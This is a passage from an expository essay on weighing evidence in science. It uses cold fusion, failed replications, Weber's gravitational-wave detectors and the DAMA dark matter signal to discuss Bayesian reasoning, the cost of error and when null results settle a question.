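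Mayo still needs a way to treat homeopathy differently from a new painkiller when both have passed the same trial. She can ask for the result to be reproduced, as Popper did, but she would ask that of the painkiller too. She can also point out that homeopathy contradicts much of chemistry, which has passed far more severe tests than any homeopathic remedy. This is sensible, but it is also most of what a Bayesian means by a low prior. Mayo doesn't assign a probability, though this omission may matter little because people disagree about the prior by factors of billions.

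Bayesians do need to answer Mayo on when to reject a claim, because Bayes' rule gives only the claim's probability. Mayo allows that they could add a rule, such as rejecting any claim whose probability falls low enough, but she says they would have to show that the rule doesn't often lead to mistakes. After three failed replications, the claim that started at even odds has a 0.9% chance of being true. That is low enough to stop studying whether words about old age make people walk slowly, but it might be far too high to ignore if the claim were that a common drug causes heart attacks.

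## The case for letting the cost of error decide, and the dispute over cold fusion

The philosopher Heather Douglas uses the examples of emergency room doctors and juries to argue that the chance of error people should tolerate depends on what the error would do. Doctors keep many people with chest pain in the hospital who turn out to be well, because sending home someone having a heart attack is a much worse mistake than keeping a healthy patient overnight. Juries let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Douglas thinks scientists should weigh their own mistakes in the same way.

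With numbers, this becomes a rule for when to act as though a claim were true:

probability of the claim > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If missing a heart attack is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary night in the hospital, doctors should admit any patient with more than a 1% chance of having a heart attack. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one, a jury should convict only when it is more than 91% sure.

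The more harm people would do by wrongly dismissing a claim, the less probable it has to be before they can safely ignore it. The philosopher Huw Price sums up this rule as "High stakes/low bar" in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), and he thinks scientists ignored it when they dismissed cold fusion. The harm may be missing something good, as when hungry sailors pass an island without looking. Missing a source of cheap, clean energy would be a very large loss.

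### What Fleischmann and Pons reported

On March 23, 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah. They had run an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs large amounts of hydrogen. They said the cell gave off more heat than the current and any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

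If Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons were right, a tabletop device could produce nuclear fusion, the process that powers stars. They announced their result early because they feared that Steven Jones, a physicist at nearby Brigham Young University with a similar but much more modest claim, would publish first.

Physicists had two strong objections. The first was electric repulsion. Deuterium nuclei are positively charged, and pushing two of them close enough to fuse takes hundreds of thousands of electron volts. An atom at room temperature has about a fortieth of one electron volt. Quantum mechanics sometimes lets nuclei tunnel through the barrier without enough energy to climb it, but the chance falls very quickly as they slow down. For two bare deuterium nuclei that collide with energy E, in thousands of electron volts (keV), it is roughly

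exp(−√(986/E))

Two deuterium nuclei colliding at 10 keV, a typical energy in a fusion reactor, have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through their electrical repulsion. At 0.25 keV the chance is about 10⁻²⁷, and at room temperature it has more than 2,700 zeros after the decimal point. Electrons around the nuclei cancel some of the repulsion, which raises the chance. But in 1989 the physicists Steven Koonin and Michael Nauenberg calculated that a quantity of ordinary deuterium gas as massive as the sun would produce only a few fusions a year.

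The second objection was that the cells released too few neutrons, and that Fleischmann and Pons had survived working beside them. About half of ordinary deuterium fusions release a neutron, so one watt of fusion heat would come with nearly a trillion neutrons per second. Anyone who worked beside such a cell for a day would probably have died of radiation sickness. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons per second, some twenty million times too few for even one watt. They suggested that most of the heat came from an unknown nuclear process.

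The calculations of repulsion and neutrons exclude ordinary fusion as the source of the heat, much as Jeffreys's calculations excluded Wegener's explanation of moving continents. They leave open some other process, but it would have to get past the same repulsion and then release its energy without the usual radiation, so Fleischmann and Pons needed two unexpected things to be true instead of one. Price answers that nobody doubts the energy is there, held in nuclei like water behind a dam, and that cold fusion needs only an unnoticed way to let it out. He therefore thinks it less improbable than the faster-than-light neutrinos that another laboratory reported in 2011.

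### The replications and two government reviews

Laboratories around the world tried to reproduce the heat, and most failed. On May 1, 1989, less than six weeks after the press conference, Koonin and the chemist Nathan Lewis, both from the California Institute of Technology, attacked the claim at a physics meeting in Baltimore. Lewis's main criticisms were that hot spots in the liquid could have distorted the temperature readings, that the palladium might have stored energy chemically and released it later, like a battery, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few control experiments. Another group later tested Fleischmann and Pons's own equipment and found no sign of fusion.

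Some laboratories did report heat or neutrons, but only occasionally. The physicist David Goodstein, who had friends on both sides of the dispute, described the work of one of these friends, Francesco Scaramuzzi. After critics called his neutron detector primitive, Scaramuzzi's group bought one of the best in the world and installed it under a mountain in Italy, where the rock blocks nearly all the neutrons that cosmic rays produce. The group still saw bursts of neutrons but still couldn't produce them on demand.

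*Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) describes how, in December 1993, Scaramuzzi told physicists in Rome that researchers might have found the condition missing from failed cold fusion experiments. American and Japanese groups were reporting that heat never appeared with fewer than 85 deuterium atoms for every 100 palladium atoms, and nearly always appeared above that level, which was very hard to reach. If they were right, most of the failed replications had tested the wrong conditions. The audience listened politely and left sorry that such a good scientist was still obsessed with cold fusion.

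The audience should have been more curious, because this was a definite claim that another laboratory could check. But if experimenters had known in 1993 how to produce the heat nearly every time, they should soon have been able to show it to anyone. Yet in 2021 ARPA-E, the US energy department's agency for high-risk research, wrote that the field still had no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand.

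The energy department reviewed the evidence twice. Its secretary asked for the first review in April 1989, a month after the announcement, because of the potential benefits. The panel's final report that November was largely negative. It advised against any special program but was sympathetic to modest funding for well-focused experiments. Messinger and colleagues complain that the panel overlooked what would be lost if the claim were wrongly rejected. Some of them work in the field, and they call their history "partial," meaning both incomplete and biased. Their complaint looks too strong, given the panel's sympathy for modest funding.

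In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to reassess the evidence for cold fusion. A third were at least somewhat convinced that nuclear reactions were happening at low energies, including one who was completely convinced. Nearly all thought agencies should consider well-designed proposals to test whether the reported heat was real. Some researchers say no funding followed.

### Google, ARPA-E and fusion in metal foils

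In 2015 Google began paying for a new investigation of cold fusion at several universities and a national laboratory, and by 2019 it had spent $10 million. The researchers reported in *Nature* that year that they had found no evidence of the effects that supporters had claimed. They had repeated experiments like those of Fleischmann and Pons and built heat-measuring devices that worked under extreme conditions. But they found it very difficult to pack enough deuterium into the palladium, so they said they couldn't rule the effect out entirely.

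ARPA-E thought the field was stuck because nobody would pay for experiments without good evidence, and nobody could get good evidence without money. In February 2023, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023), it announced $10 million for eight projects to "break the stalemate". Its director said the teams might also show conclusively that the area had no promise, as ISCMNS's *U.S. Department of Energy Announces $10mm in Funding to Projects Studying LENR* reports. (LENR, for low-energy nuclear reactions, is the name that many researchers now prefer to cold fusion.)

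Only one of the projects described in ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions*, a $1.1 million study at the University of Michigan, sets out to test claims of excess heat. Most of the others look for neutrons and other nuclear products. This is a sensible choice, since a laboratory can mismeasure heat in many ways, while a neutron of the right energy is direct evidence of fusion. But most of the money therefore went to work that could not settle whether Fleischmann and Pons had found a source of heat.

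The best-known recent results also concern fusion rates. In August 2025, a University of British Columbia team that had grown out of Google's program published an experiment in *Nature*. It fired a beam of deuterium ions at a palladium target and used an electrochemical cell to push more deuterium into the metal from behind. UBC's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) says one volt had the same effect as 800 atmospheres of pressure and raised the fusion rate by an average of 15%. The team counted neutrons and did not measure heat. Nature Asia gives the output as about a billionth of a watt for 15 watts of input, so the device would have to produce about 15 billion times as much power to break even.

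The ions in that beam had hundreds of thousands of times as much energy as atoms at room temperature, so it was unsurprising that some of them fused. *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime* (Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues, 2026) reports a more surprising result from firing much slower deuterium ions into palladium and titanium foils a quarter of a millimeter thick. The fusion rate fell steeply as the researchers lowered the ions' energy from 6.5 keV, as theory predicts, but it stopped falling below about 2 keV. At 0.25 keV it was more than 10¹⁸ times the rate predicted for bare nuclei.

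That number sounds as if it should power a city. But the prediction it multiplies is absurdly small, with a tunneling chance of about 10⁻²⁷, and the absolute rate is still far too low to be useful for energy. Part of the increase was also expected, because a metal's electrons shield the nuclei from each other. Physicists describe the shielding as a bonus energy U added to the collision:

exp(−√(986/(E + U)))

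At the higher energies, a U of 0.8 keV fitted the plain palladium and 1.7 keV fitted palladium with extra deuterium added. With U at 1.7 keV, the formula predicts an increase of about 10¹⁷ at the lowest energy. To match their measurements there, the researchers needed a U of about 3 keV, and they don't know why. They suspect that deuterium collects around defects near the surface, and that the slowest ions don't get past this region.

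A Polish physicist, Konrad Czerski, disagrees. His group had seen a similar plateau about two years earlier, and Physics World's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* reports that the two groups' results agree well for palladium but differ for titanium. Czerski thinks the extra fusions happen between deuterium nuclei moving only at thermal speeds. *Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) gives some evidence for this. The energy of a proton from fusion should depend partly on the incoming ion's speed, but below 6 keV most of the protons from palladium had the same energy whatever the speed of the beam. However, the detector was not precise enough to properly separate these protons from those whose energy did vary with the beam.

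If Czerski is right, part of what people meant by cold fusion does happen, though at a tiny rate and in a metal under bombardment. In a test much closer to what Fleischmann and Pons did, Karahadian and colleagues left the electrochemical cell running but switched off the beam, and the fusion signal disappeared. Their proton detector recorded only about one false count every six days.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Result |
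|---|---|---|
| Fleischmann and Pons, 1989 | Heat, some neutrons | Excess heat, which most laboratories could not reproduce |
| Google's program, 2019 | Heat and nuclear products | No excess heat |
| University of British Columbia, 2025 | Neutrons only | 15% more fusion, with a beam |
| Karahadian and colleagues, 2026 | Protons and neutrons | Far more fusion than expected at low energies, and none detected without the beam |

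The 2026 result weakens the first of the two theoretical objections, because it shows that physicists can't assume they know how fast nuclei fuse inside a metal. It doesn't weaken the second, because the researchers recognized fusion in the plateau by its usual protons, and fusion that produces those protons should produce about as many neutrons. So this process would be a poor explanation for heat without radiation, even if it were a trillion times faster.

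### Price's dilemma

Price asks what justified scientists in rejecting cold fusion. If it was the failed replications, the rejection was provisional, because later experiments might succeed, and scientists should have been eager to hear about any that did. If it was theory, it is hard to see why anyone treated the replications as so important. And the physicists he has asked call cold fusion very unlikely rather than impossible.

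Scientists can answer that they relied on both theory and failed replications. Suppose theory left the odds of cold fusion at 1 to 1,000, and ten laboratories then looked for it and found nothing. The right conditions are hard to reach, so suppose each laboratory had only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. Ten independent failures have a combined Bayes factor of about 0.05, which lowers the odds to about 1 to 21,000. If the claim had started at even odds, the same failures would have left it with a chance of more than 4%. A physicist can therefore admit that neither theory nor the replications ruled out cold fusion and still think it very improbable.

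This also explains the attention cold fusion received. A palladium electrode and some heavy water cost little, and the potential benefit was enormous, so it made sense for laboratories to test the claim even though almost nobody expected it to be true. Price should approve of these tests, since they followed his own principle.

But much of his argument still holds. If every laboratory put too little deuterium into its palladium, the ten failures are hardly stronger evidence than one, and the odds are still about 1 to 1,400. Google's researchers also had difficulty getting enough deuterium into palladium thirty years later, which gives this possibility some support.

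Price is also right that the failures of 1989 don't justify refusing to read an experiment from 2009. Those failures lowered the odds that cold fusion is real, but a new result should still change the odds according to the strength of its evidence. A sporadic report of a few watts may not change them much, because small errors in measuring heat are common, and people who try an experiment dozens of times will publish the runs that worked.

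### The reputation trap

Price thinks the real reason scientists ignored the later reports was fear for their reputations. In what he calls a reputation trap, a subject has such a bad reputation that anyone who looks into it seriously gets one too. Other scientists stay away, and those already in the trap can't argue their way out because nobody respectable will listen to them. A US Navy scientist recalled that colleagues had considered work on cold fusion "a career ender".

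Goodstein's account of cold fusion researchers illustrates the hot stove effect. Journals almost never published their papers, so the papers didn't get the criticism that would have improved them. Researchers who felt besieged were also reluctant to criticize each other in case outsiders used the criticism against the whole field, and cranks flourished.

There is good evidence that the trap existed and that people with enough money or standing could escape it. Google, the European Union and ARPA-E have each put roughly $10 million into this research since 2015. Google's reputation made it easier for others to follow, including the Navy scientist's laboratory, as we would expect from Price's argument.

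The trouble with the reputation trap is that believers can use it to explain almost any silence. If a company claims to have a working reactor and no newspaper covers it, Price says science journalists are afraid to. They may be, but journalists also don't cover reactors that don't work, and a person who always blames the trap will never learn anything from the lack of news.

A bad reputation can also be good evidence. Price became interested in cold fusion in 2011 through Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. A physicist friend of Price's, who had never looked at the reactor, distrusted Rossi partly because of his checkered past. By 2015 Rossi had a US patent, a respectable American backer, and two favorable reports by Swedish and Italian physicists, one after a month-long test. Then the backer refused to pay him an $89 million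 success fee, Rossi sued, and they settled in 2017. Price now says there is evidence of dishonesty.

### What a 1-in-1,000 chance is worth

Price suggests that a claim deserves serious attention if it has at least a 5% chance of being true, and he thinks cold fusion easily meets that threshold. His critics mostly accepted the principle but put the probability far lower. They may have conceded too much by arguing over whether cold fusion reaches 5%, because the right threshold depends on what the research costs and what it might achieve.

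Suppose that a new energy source has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real. A research program to find out costs $10 million. If the effect is real, the program has an even chance of detecting it, and the discovery would be worth $100 billion. Then

expected gain = 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $100 billion − $10 million = $40 million

The program has only a 1-in-2,000 chance of finding something real, but it is still a good investment for a funder rich enough to make many such bets. With these invented figures, the funder should pay to test any claim with more than a 1-in-5,000 chance of being true. A claim with a 1-in-21,000 chance would return only about $2.4 million on average on the $10 million spent.

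This calculation leaves out false positives, which Price says cost very little. Utah's legislature voted $5 million for cold fusion research in 1989, and the institute it funded closed within a few years. Rossi's backers also lost substantial sums. Suppose the program has a 5% chance of reporting an effect that isn't there, and that people then waste $500 million developing it. This adds an expected cost of about $25 million and cuts the gain from $40 million to $15 million.

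The funder also has to know when to stop. If the program finds nothing, the chance that the effect is real falls to about 1 in 1,900. A second program like the first would have an expected return of $26 million and an expected cost of $35 million, so the funder should not pay for it. If the calculation left out the cost of false positives, the funder should stop after three failures instead of one. Either way, the case for funding a long shot once does not justify funding it for thirty years, unless new evidence arrives or someone designs a much better test.

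Few funders can pay for every project with a positive expected gain. If another team offers a 10% chance of a battery worth $2 billion for the same $10 million, its expected gain is $190 million, and a funder who can afford only one project should choose the battery. *New Scientist* argued in 2016 that people with money to spare should take the risk on cold fusion. Price compared this with telling ships to ignore icebergs unless somebody had a compelling reason to expect one. But a captain can usually avoid the ice by taking a slower route, whereas an energy agency has hundreds of possible projects and can afford only a few.

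Research can have benefits that the cost calculation leaves out. Two of the physicists behind the 2026 foil experiment, Thomas Schenkel and Jeremy Munday, entered the field through Google's program, and Berkeley Lab's *When it comes to fusion materials matter* (2026) says ARPA-E paid for the experiment. The lab hopes for compact neutron generators that could scan cargo or treat patients. The physicist Edward Teller had argued for this kind of research in October 1989. He said that even a small reaction rate would be a great discovery if it was much larger than the tunneling formula allowed, and that talk of applications was "completely premature". This was better advice than calling for a crash program or a ban.

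### Claims that promise too much

*Models for nuclear fusion in the solid state* (2025) quotes ARPA-E as saying that low-energy nuclear reactions could transform energy, defense, transportation and space travel, if anyone can demonstrate them irrefutably and scale them up. Inventors of perpetual motion machines could say the same. If a claim needs less evidence when its potential benefits are larger, people can get attention for a weak claim by promising more. In the example, someone who promised $100 trillion instead of $100 billion could ask for the same $10 million with only a 1-in-5-million chance of being right.

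In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an extreme case of this, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. You don't believe him, but you can't be completely certain he is lying, and he can always raise the number until the expected deaths outweigh five dollars.

One solution is to lower the probability assigned to a claim at least as fast as the promised benefit grows. If a promise a thousand times larger is at most a thousandth as probable, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Lowering the probability this way is often reasonable, because people who make things up can promise anything, while real discoveries that large are very rare. It is harder to justify as a general rule, because a larger benefit doesn't always make a claim less probable. A drug that cures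 a common disease needn't be less probable than one that cures a rare disease.

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This blocks the mugger's argument, but it gives bad results when many small risks add up. A captain who ignored every 1-in-10,000 risk would eventually lose the ship if he faced enough of them.

The practical problem for most funders is that nobody can tell a 1-in-1,000 chance from a 1-in-1,000,000 chance by feel. If an agency ranks hundreds of long shots by expected value, it will tend to put the ones whose chances it has most overestimated at the top. So it should ask what evidence distinguishes a claim from others that promise as much. Cold fusion does much better on this question than a mugger who claims magic powers. Trained electrochemists reported the heat, a third of the Energy Department's reviewers in 2004 were at least somewhat convinced,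 and an experiment could settle a good part of the question. That is a fair case for funding research a few million dollars at a time, with a limit set in advance.

Price, who helped found a Cambridge center that studies threats to human survival, cares about cold fusion partly because he thinks warnings of technological catastrophe can fall into the same trap. Such warnings tend to be new, speculative and backed by little data, and wrongly dismissing one could be disastrous. The argument applies to these warnings with the same limits, because people can invent catastrophes as easily as energy sources and some precautions are very expensive.

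### Belief and the price of being wrong

The harm an error would do can't change how probable a claim is. A ship full of passengers is no more likely to have icebergs in front of it than an empty one. If Maria badly needs cold fusion to be real, that need gives her a reason to look for it but not to expect to find it.

Douglas's argument therefore seems to concern only what people do. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't fully separate belief from action, because they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied three years later that they needn't accept anything, because they can report a probability and let doctors, voters and generals decide what to do with it.

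Douglas answers Jeffrey well by pointing out that scientists make choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer, pathologists classifying the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumors. Someone has to decide what to do with the doubtful slides, and calling them all healthy makes researchers more likely to miss a poison. So the cost of error can properly affect how researchers handle doubtful data, but they should say how they handled it so that a reader who would have chosen differently can correct for it.

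Public statements are also actions. Calling cold fusion "long-discredited" in a journal can discourage young scientists from studying it, so the editors should consider the consequences of being wrong. They could say that the claim is very improbable but still worth a few careful tests, which is close to what Google's researchers said in 2019.

Price draws the same distinction, but he went further than recommending research. In his 2015 essay he wrote that cold fusion was probably about to become mainstream. He bet several critics, at long odds, that within three years either Rossi or a Californian inventor named Robert Godes would produce fairly convincing evidence of a device that gave out substantially more heat than it took in. In March 2019 he thought it much more likely than not that Godes had such a device. A few months later, three physicists acting as judges ruled that neither man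 had produced such evidence, though they were more open to the idea that the field deserved attention.

In 2022 Price gave at least 80% credence to claims by another company, Clean Planet, that it had built devices that produced large amounts of heat from hydrogen. The Japanese boiler maker Miura had invested in Clean Planet and was helping it develop industrial boilers. The companies planned a prototype for 2022 and a commercial product for 2023.

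A boiler like that on the market would have ended the dispute, but the dispute continues. In July 2026 Karahadian and colleagues wrote that fusion in solids is "not presently relevant for energy production". Czerski, who is far more hopeful, told Physics World a month later that such research could "finally lead" to commercial applications. Start-ups often miss their launch dates, so the delay doesn't prove that Clean Planet's claims are false. But if silence three years after the launch date is five times as probable when the claims are false as when they are true, an 80% probability that they are true should fall to about 44%.

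The 80% was too high to begin with. Price reasoned that the company must be right, sincerely mistaken or dishonest. He judged dishonesty vanishingly unlikely and a gross mistake less than 20% likely, and assigned the remaining probability to cold fusion. He should have compared how probable each explanation was before he heard about the company, as Jaynes did with Mrs. Stewart. If about one energy start-up in ten would make impressive claims by mistake or dishonestly, and cold fusion had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being real, then the claims raise that chance to only about 1%. By the sums above, a 1% chance would still justify spending $10 million on a test.

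## When failed replications and null results settle a question

People like to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, but often it is. If Anna looks around a small apartment and sees no piano, she can be sure there isn't one. If she sees no spider, she has learned almost nothing, because a spider could easily be behind the fridge. The difference is in how likely she was to find the thing if it was there:

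Bayes factor of finding nothing = P(finding nothing if it is there) / P(finding nothing if it isn't)

The factor is close to zero for the piano and might be 0.95 for the spider. It is below 1 even for the spider because, if seeing a spider would make Anna more confident that the apartment has one, not seeing a spider has to make her a little less confident. A search with no chance of success has a factor of exactly 1, so nobody has learned anything about whether Russell's teapot exists by failing to see it.

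A null result often puts an upper limit on how common something could be without ruling it out. Suppose doctors give a drug to n patients and none of them has a stroke. If each patient's risk were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 patients without a stroke, doctors can be fairly confident that the risk is below 1%, and after 3,000 that it is below 0.1%, but they can't show that it is zero this way, however many patients they treat.

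### When replications share a fault

In June 2009 Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic. Its two flight recorders carried beacons designed to ping for at least 30 days. Ships towed listening equipment near the plane's last reported position but detected no pings, and later searches concentrated on other places. In early 2011 analysts at the consulting firm Metron used Bayes' rule to calculate where the wreck would probably be if both beacons had failed. The calculation pointed back to the area near the last reported position, and underwater vehicles with sonar found the wreck there after about a week.

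One missing condition can spoil several replications, just as one crash can break two beacons. If each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving and they failed independently, both would fail only 4% of the time, but a shared cause makes it more likely that both fail.

Take three failed replications, each with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false positive. If they are independent, they lower a claim from 50% to 0.9%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all three laboratories missed something the effect needs, as the cold fusion laboratories may have done with deuterium. In that case they would have seen nothing whether or not the claim is true. If s is the probability of such a shared fault, then N failures have a combined

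Bayes factor = s + (1 − s) × 0.21ᴺ

| Failed replications | Claim that starts at 50%, no shared fault | The same claim, 10% chance of a shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 22% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.00002% | 9% |

After the third failure, repeating the same experiment accomplishes almost nothing. Mrs. Stewart's scores in telepathy tests were limited in a similar way, because the possibility of deception kept additional guesses from making telepathy more credible.

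By the same calculation, if the claim is true, the probability that all three laboratories left out something necessary has risen from 10% to 92%. The claim's defenders should therefore work out what was missing and run the experiment with it. If they can't suggest anything, 10% was probably too high.

In Earp and Trafimow's main example, an admirer of a famous researcher starts at odds of 50 to 1 that a finding is true. Ten laboratories then fail to reproduce it, with Bayes factors between 0.5 and 0.8, and the odds drop to 0.54 to 1, so the admirer now thinks the finding is more likely false than true. But Earp and Trafimow multiply the ten factors as if the failures were independent. If there were even a 5% chance that the laboratories shared a fault, the admirer's odds would still be about 3 to 1 in favor of the finding.

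They also imagine a million researchers failing to reproduce a result, and say most scientists would rightly conclude that the original researcher was wrong. That conclusion is reasonable if the million researchers worked in different ways, but much less so if they all followed the same published instructions, which left out a step.

If a replication varies the method, a defender of the original finding can blame any failure on the variation. Earp and Trafimow want direct replications first because, they point out, researchers who change the method tend to publish their successes and explain away their failures, so a false finding can survive for years. They also discuss whether the original researcher should help. She knows details missing from the published paper, but she also has a strong motive to see the replication succeed. One compromise would be to let her approve the procedure in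 advance but keep her away from the data.

### Dividing the blame between a claim and its assumptions

People can always blame a failed prediction on an auxiliary assumption, so the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that someone with enough imagination could permanently save any theory.

In 2001 the philosopher Michael Strevens used Bayes' rule to work out how much of the blame the claim and the assumptions should each take. Let h be the claim and a the assumptions that the test relies on. A failed prediction shows that h and a are not both true. If they were independent beforehand, the claim's new probability is

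P(h) × (1 − P(a)) / (1 − P(h) × P(a))

and swapping h and a gives the new probability of the assumptions.

| | Claim: before → after | Assumptions: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted theory, doubtful instrument | 90% → 78% | 60% → 13% |
| Trusted theory, well-tested instrument | 90% → 8% | 99% → 91% |
| Doubtful claim, good instrument | 10% → 1% | 90% → 89% |

When a test result conflicts with a claim, whichever of the two was less probable beforehand is more likely to be at fault. In 2011, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Nearly everyone suspected the equipment rather than relativity, and the team did find a loose cable. When a doubtful claim fails a test, people suspect the claim instead. Both judgments follow the same rule, although defenders of unpopular claims complain of a double standard.

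The formula also shows the value of testing an instrument before using it. A failed test of a trusted theory barely lowers people's confidence in the theory if they doubt the instrument, but it leaves them with almost none if they are 99% sure the instrument works.

Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman replied in 2005 that Strevens's formula leaves out some of the ways a result can bear on a claim. They have a point. If a thermometer in a glass of water reads 5,000 degrees, it is broken, however much anyone trusted it beforehand. So the formula works best when the failure itself gives no hint of what went wrong.

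### Joseph Weber and the experimenters' regress

Scientists can't always test an instrument on something they already understand. The sociologist Harry Collins studied this problem in the 1970s by interviewing physicists who were looking for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts.

Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built gravitational wave detectors from aluminum cylinders weighing more than a ton. A passing wave should make a cylinder ring slightly, and crystals glued to its surface would turn the vibration into an electrical signal. Heat and noise make a cylinder vibrate all the time, so Weber looked for moments when the vibrations of two cylinders about 1,000 kilometers apart jumped simultaneously. In 1969 he announced that he had found such moments. Theorists objected that to produce waves this strong, the galaxy would have to turn roughly a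 thousand suns' worth of matter into energy every year.

At least half a dozen groups built their own detectors, and by 1975 nearly all of them had reported finding no gravitational waves. Weber could answer that their detectors weren't good enough. To tell whether a detector was good, physicists needed to know whether it would pick up gravitational waves when they arrived, but they needed a good detector to know whether any had arrived. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

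Collins had also studied people trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that nobody succeeded from written instructions alone, and that those who did succeed had spent time with someone who already had a working laser. They could easily tell when theirs worked, because the beam made concrete smoke. Weber's critics had no comparable way to tell whether their own experiments worked. According to Earp and Trafimow, Collins concluded that physicists tend to settle such disputes by negotiating over who counts as a competent experimenter.

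The philosopher and physicist Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the critics had much better reasons than that. They sent small electrical pulses of known energy into their detectors and checked that they could detect them. Weber's method of analyzing the data was worse at finding these pulses than theirs. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, which his method was better at finding. So some of the critics also ran his method on their own data, and still found nothing.

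They also found mistakes in Weber's work. An error in his computer program had created nearly all the coincidences on one of his tapes. He also reported coincidences with a detector in Rochester, New York, before learning that the two groups had recorded their times in different time zones, so the events he had matched were about four hours apart.

Collins is right that an electrical kick is a substitute for a gravitational wave, and that physicists have to assume the cylinder responds to both in the same way. But physicists had long tested how metal vibrates before anyone argued about Weber. In Strevens's terms, the assumption had a high probability that didn't depend on the disputed claim, so the argument isn't circular. The time zone mistake is even harder to explain away, since no theory of gravitational waves predicts coincidences between events four hours apart.

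In September 2015 the LIGO observatory detected gravitational waves from two colliding black holes. The waves stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 10²¹, roughly 100,000 times less than Weber's cylinders could detect. Physicists were still right to reject Weber's detections. The null results of the 1970s were strong evidence against waves as large as the ones he reported, but they were no evidence against waves as weak as Einstein's theory predicted, because the detectors had practically no chance of detecting those.

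To address the calibration problem, a few of LIGO's physicists secretly added a fake signal to the data in 2010. Their colleagues spent months analyzing it and writing a paper before they learned it was fake.

### DAMA's yearly cycle

Astronomers infer from the effects of gravity that about 27% of the energy in the universe is dark matter, but nobody has identified what it is made of. If it is made of particles, the sun is moving through a cloud of them that fills the galaxy. The earth's motion around the sun adds to its speed through the cloud in early June and subtracts from it in December. A detector should therefore record slightly more collisions with these particles in June than in December, just as a cyclist meets more raindrops when riding faster.

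Since the 1990s a team led by the Italian physicist Rita Bernabei has reported this pattern. Its DAMA experiments ran under 1,400 meters of rock at Gran Sasso in Italy and used crystals of sodium iodide, which flash when a particle hits them. The team first announced a yearly cycle in 1997, and its last detector, DAMA/LIBRA, collected data until 2024. The team describes the change in the rate of flashes as

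R(t) = S × cos(2π(t − t₀) / 1 year)

where t₀ is June 2 and S is the amplitude, or how far the rate rises above and falls below its average. For flashes with energies of 1 to 6 keV, S is 0.0105 per day for each kilogram of crystal and each keV. For all 250 kilograms, this comes to about 13 extra flashes a day in June and 13 fewer in December.

The effect is small, but the DAMA team measured it for a very long time. *Hunting dark matter* (Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues, 2026) gives its latest statistical significance as 13.9σ, where σ is one standard deviation. *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors* (Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa, 2026) calls the cycle "unequivocal", even though all three authors belong to teams that set out to test DAMA's claim. The cycle appears only at low energies and only when a single crystal flashes, as expected if dark matter particles hardly ever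 collide with anything twice.

So luck can't explain the cycle, but as with Mrs. Stewart's scores, ruling out luck doesn't identify the cause. Many things change with the seasons, and more years of data from Gran Sasso would not distinguish dark matter from something else there with a yearly cycle. The team checked temperature, radon gas, electronic noise, neutrons and muons (particles that cosmic rays produce in the atmosphere), and concluded that none of them could produce the effect.

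### Why xenon detectors could not settle it

Other physicists built dark matter detectors from other materials. Those that use liquid xenon are now more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's to the standard kinds of dark matter particle, and they have found none. But a null result in xenon counts against DAMA's signal in sodium iodide only if physicists assume something about how dark matter behaves.

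One assumption concerns its mass. The most energy that a dark matter particle of mass m and speed v can give to a nucleus of mass M is

E = 2μ²v² / M, where μ = mM / (m + M)

A particle ten times as heavy as a proton can give a sodium nucleus about three times as much energy as it can give a much heavier xenon nucleus. Some light particles could therefore produce visible flashes in DAMA's crystals but collide too weakly with xenon to be noticed. Dark matter might also interact differently with protons and neutrons, or its interactions might depend on the spin of the nucleus. Physicists also have to estimate how fast the particles move and how many there are. Kahlhoefer and colleagues say reasonable estimates of dark matter's density near the sun differ by a factor of two.

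Physicists have worked through many of these possibilities, and the results count strongly against DAMA's claim. According to Martinez and colleagues, data from xenon experiments rule out the simplest theory of the signal by orders of magnitude. If the particles respond to the spin of protons, experiments using fluorine should have detected them, and if they respond to the spin of neutrons, the xenon experiments should have.

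DAMA's own data also fit the simplest theory badly. When the team improved its detector to record flashes down to 1 keV, that theory predicted that the effect would rise steeply below 2 keV if the particles were light, or shrink if they were heavy. Instead, the effect rose gently. The team replied that uncertainties about the galaxy and the detector could explain the mismatch.

Theorists can still propose a kind of dark matter that DAMA would detect and xenon detectors wouldn't, but only by finely adjusting its properties. The need for such adjustment makes DAMA's claim to have detected dark matter improbable, though this argument depends partly on judging which theories are too contrived to believe.

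### Repeating DAMA with the same crystals

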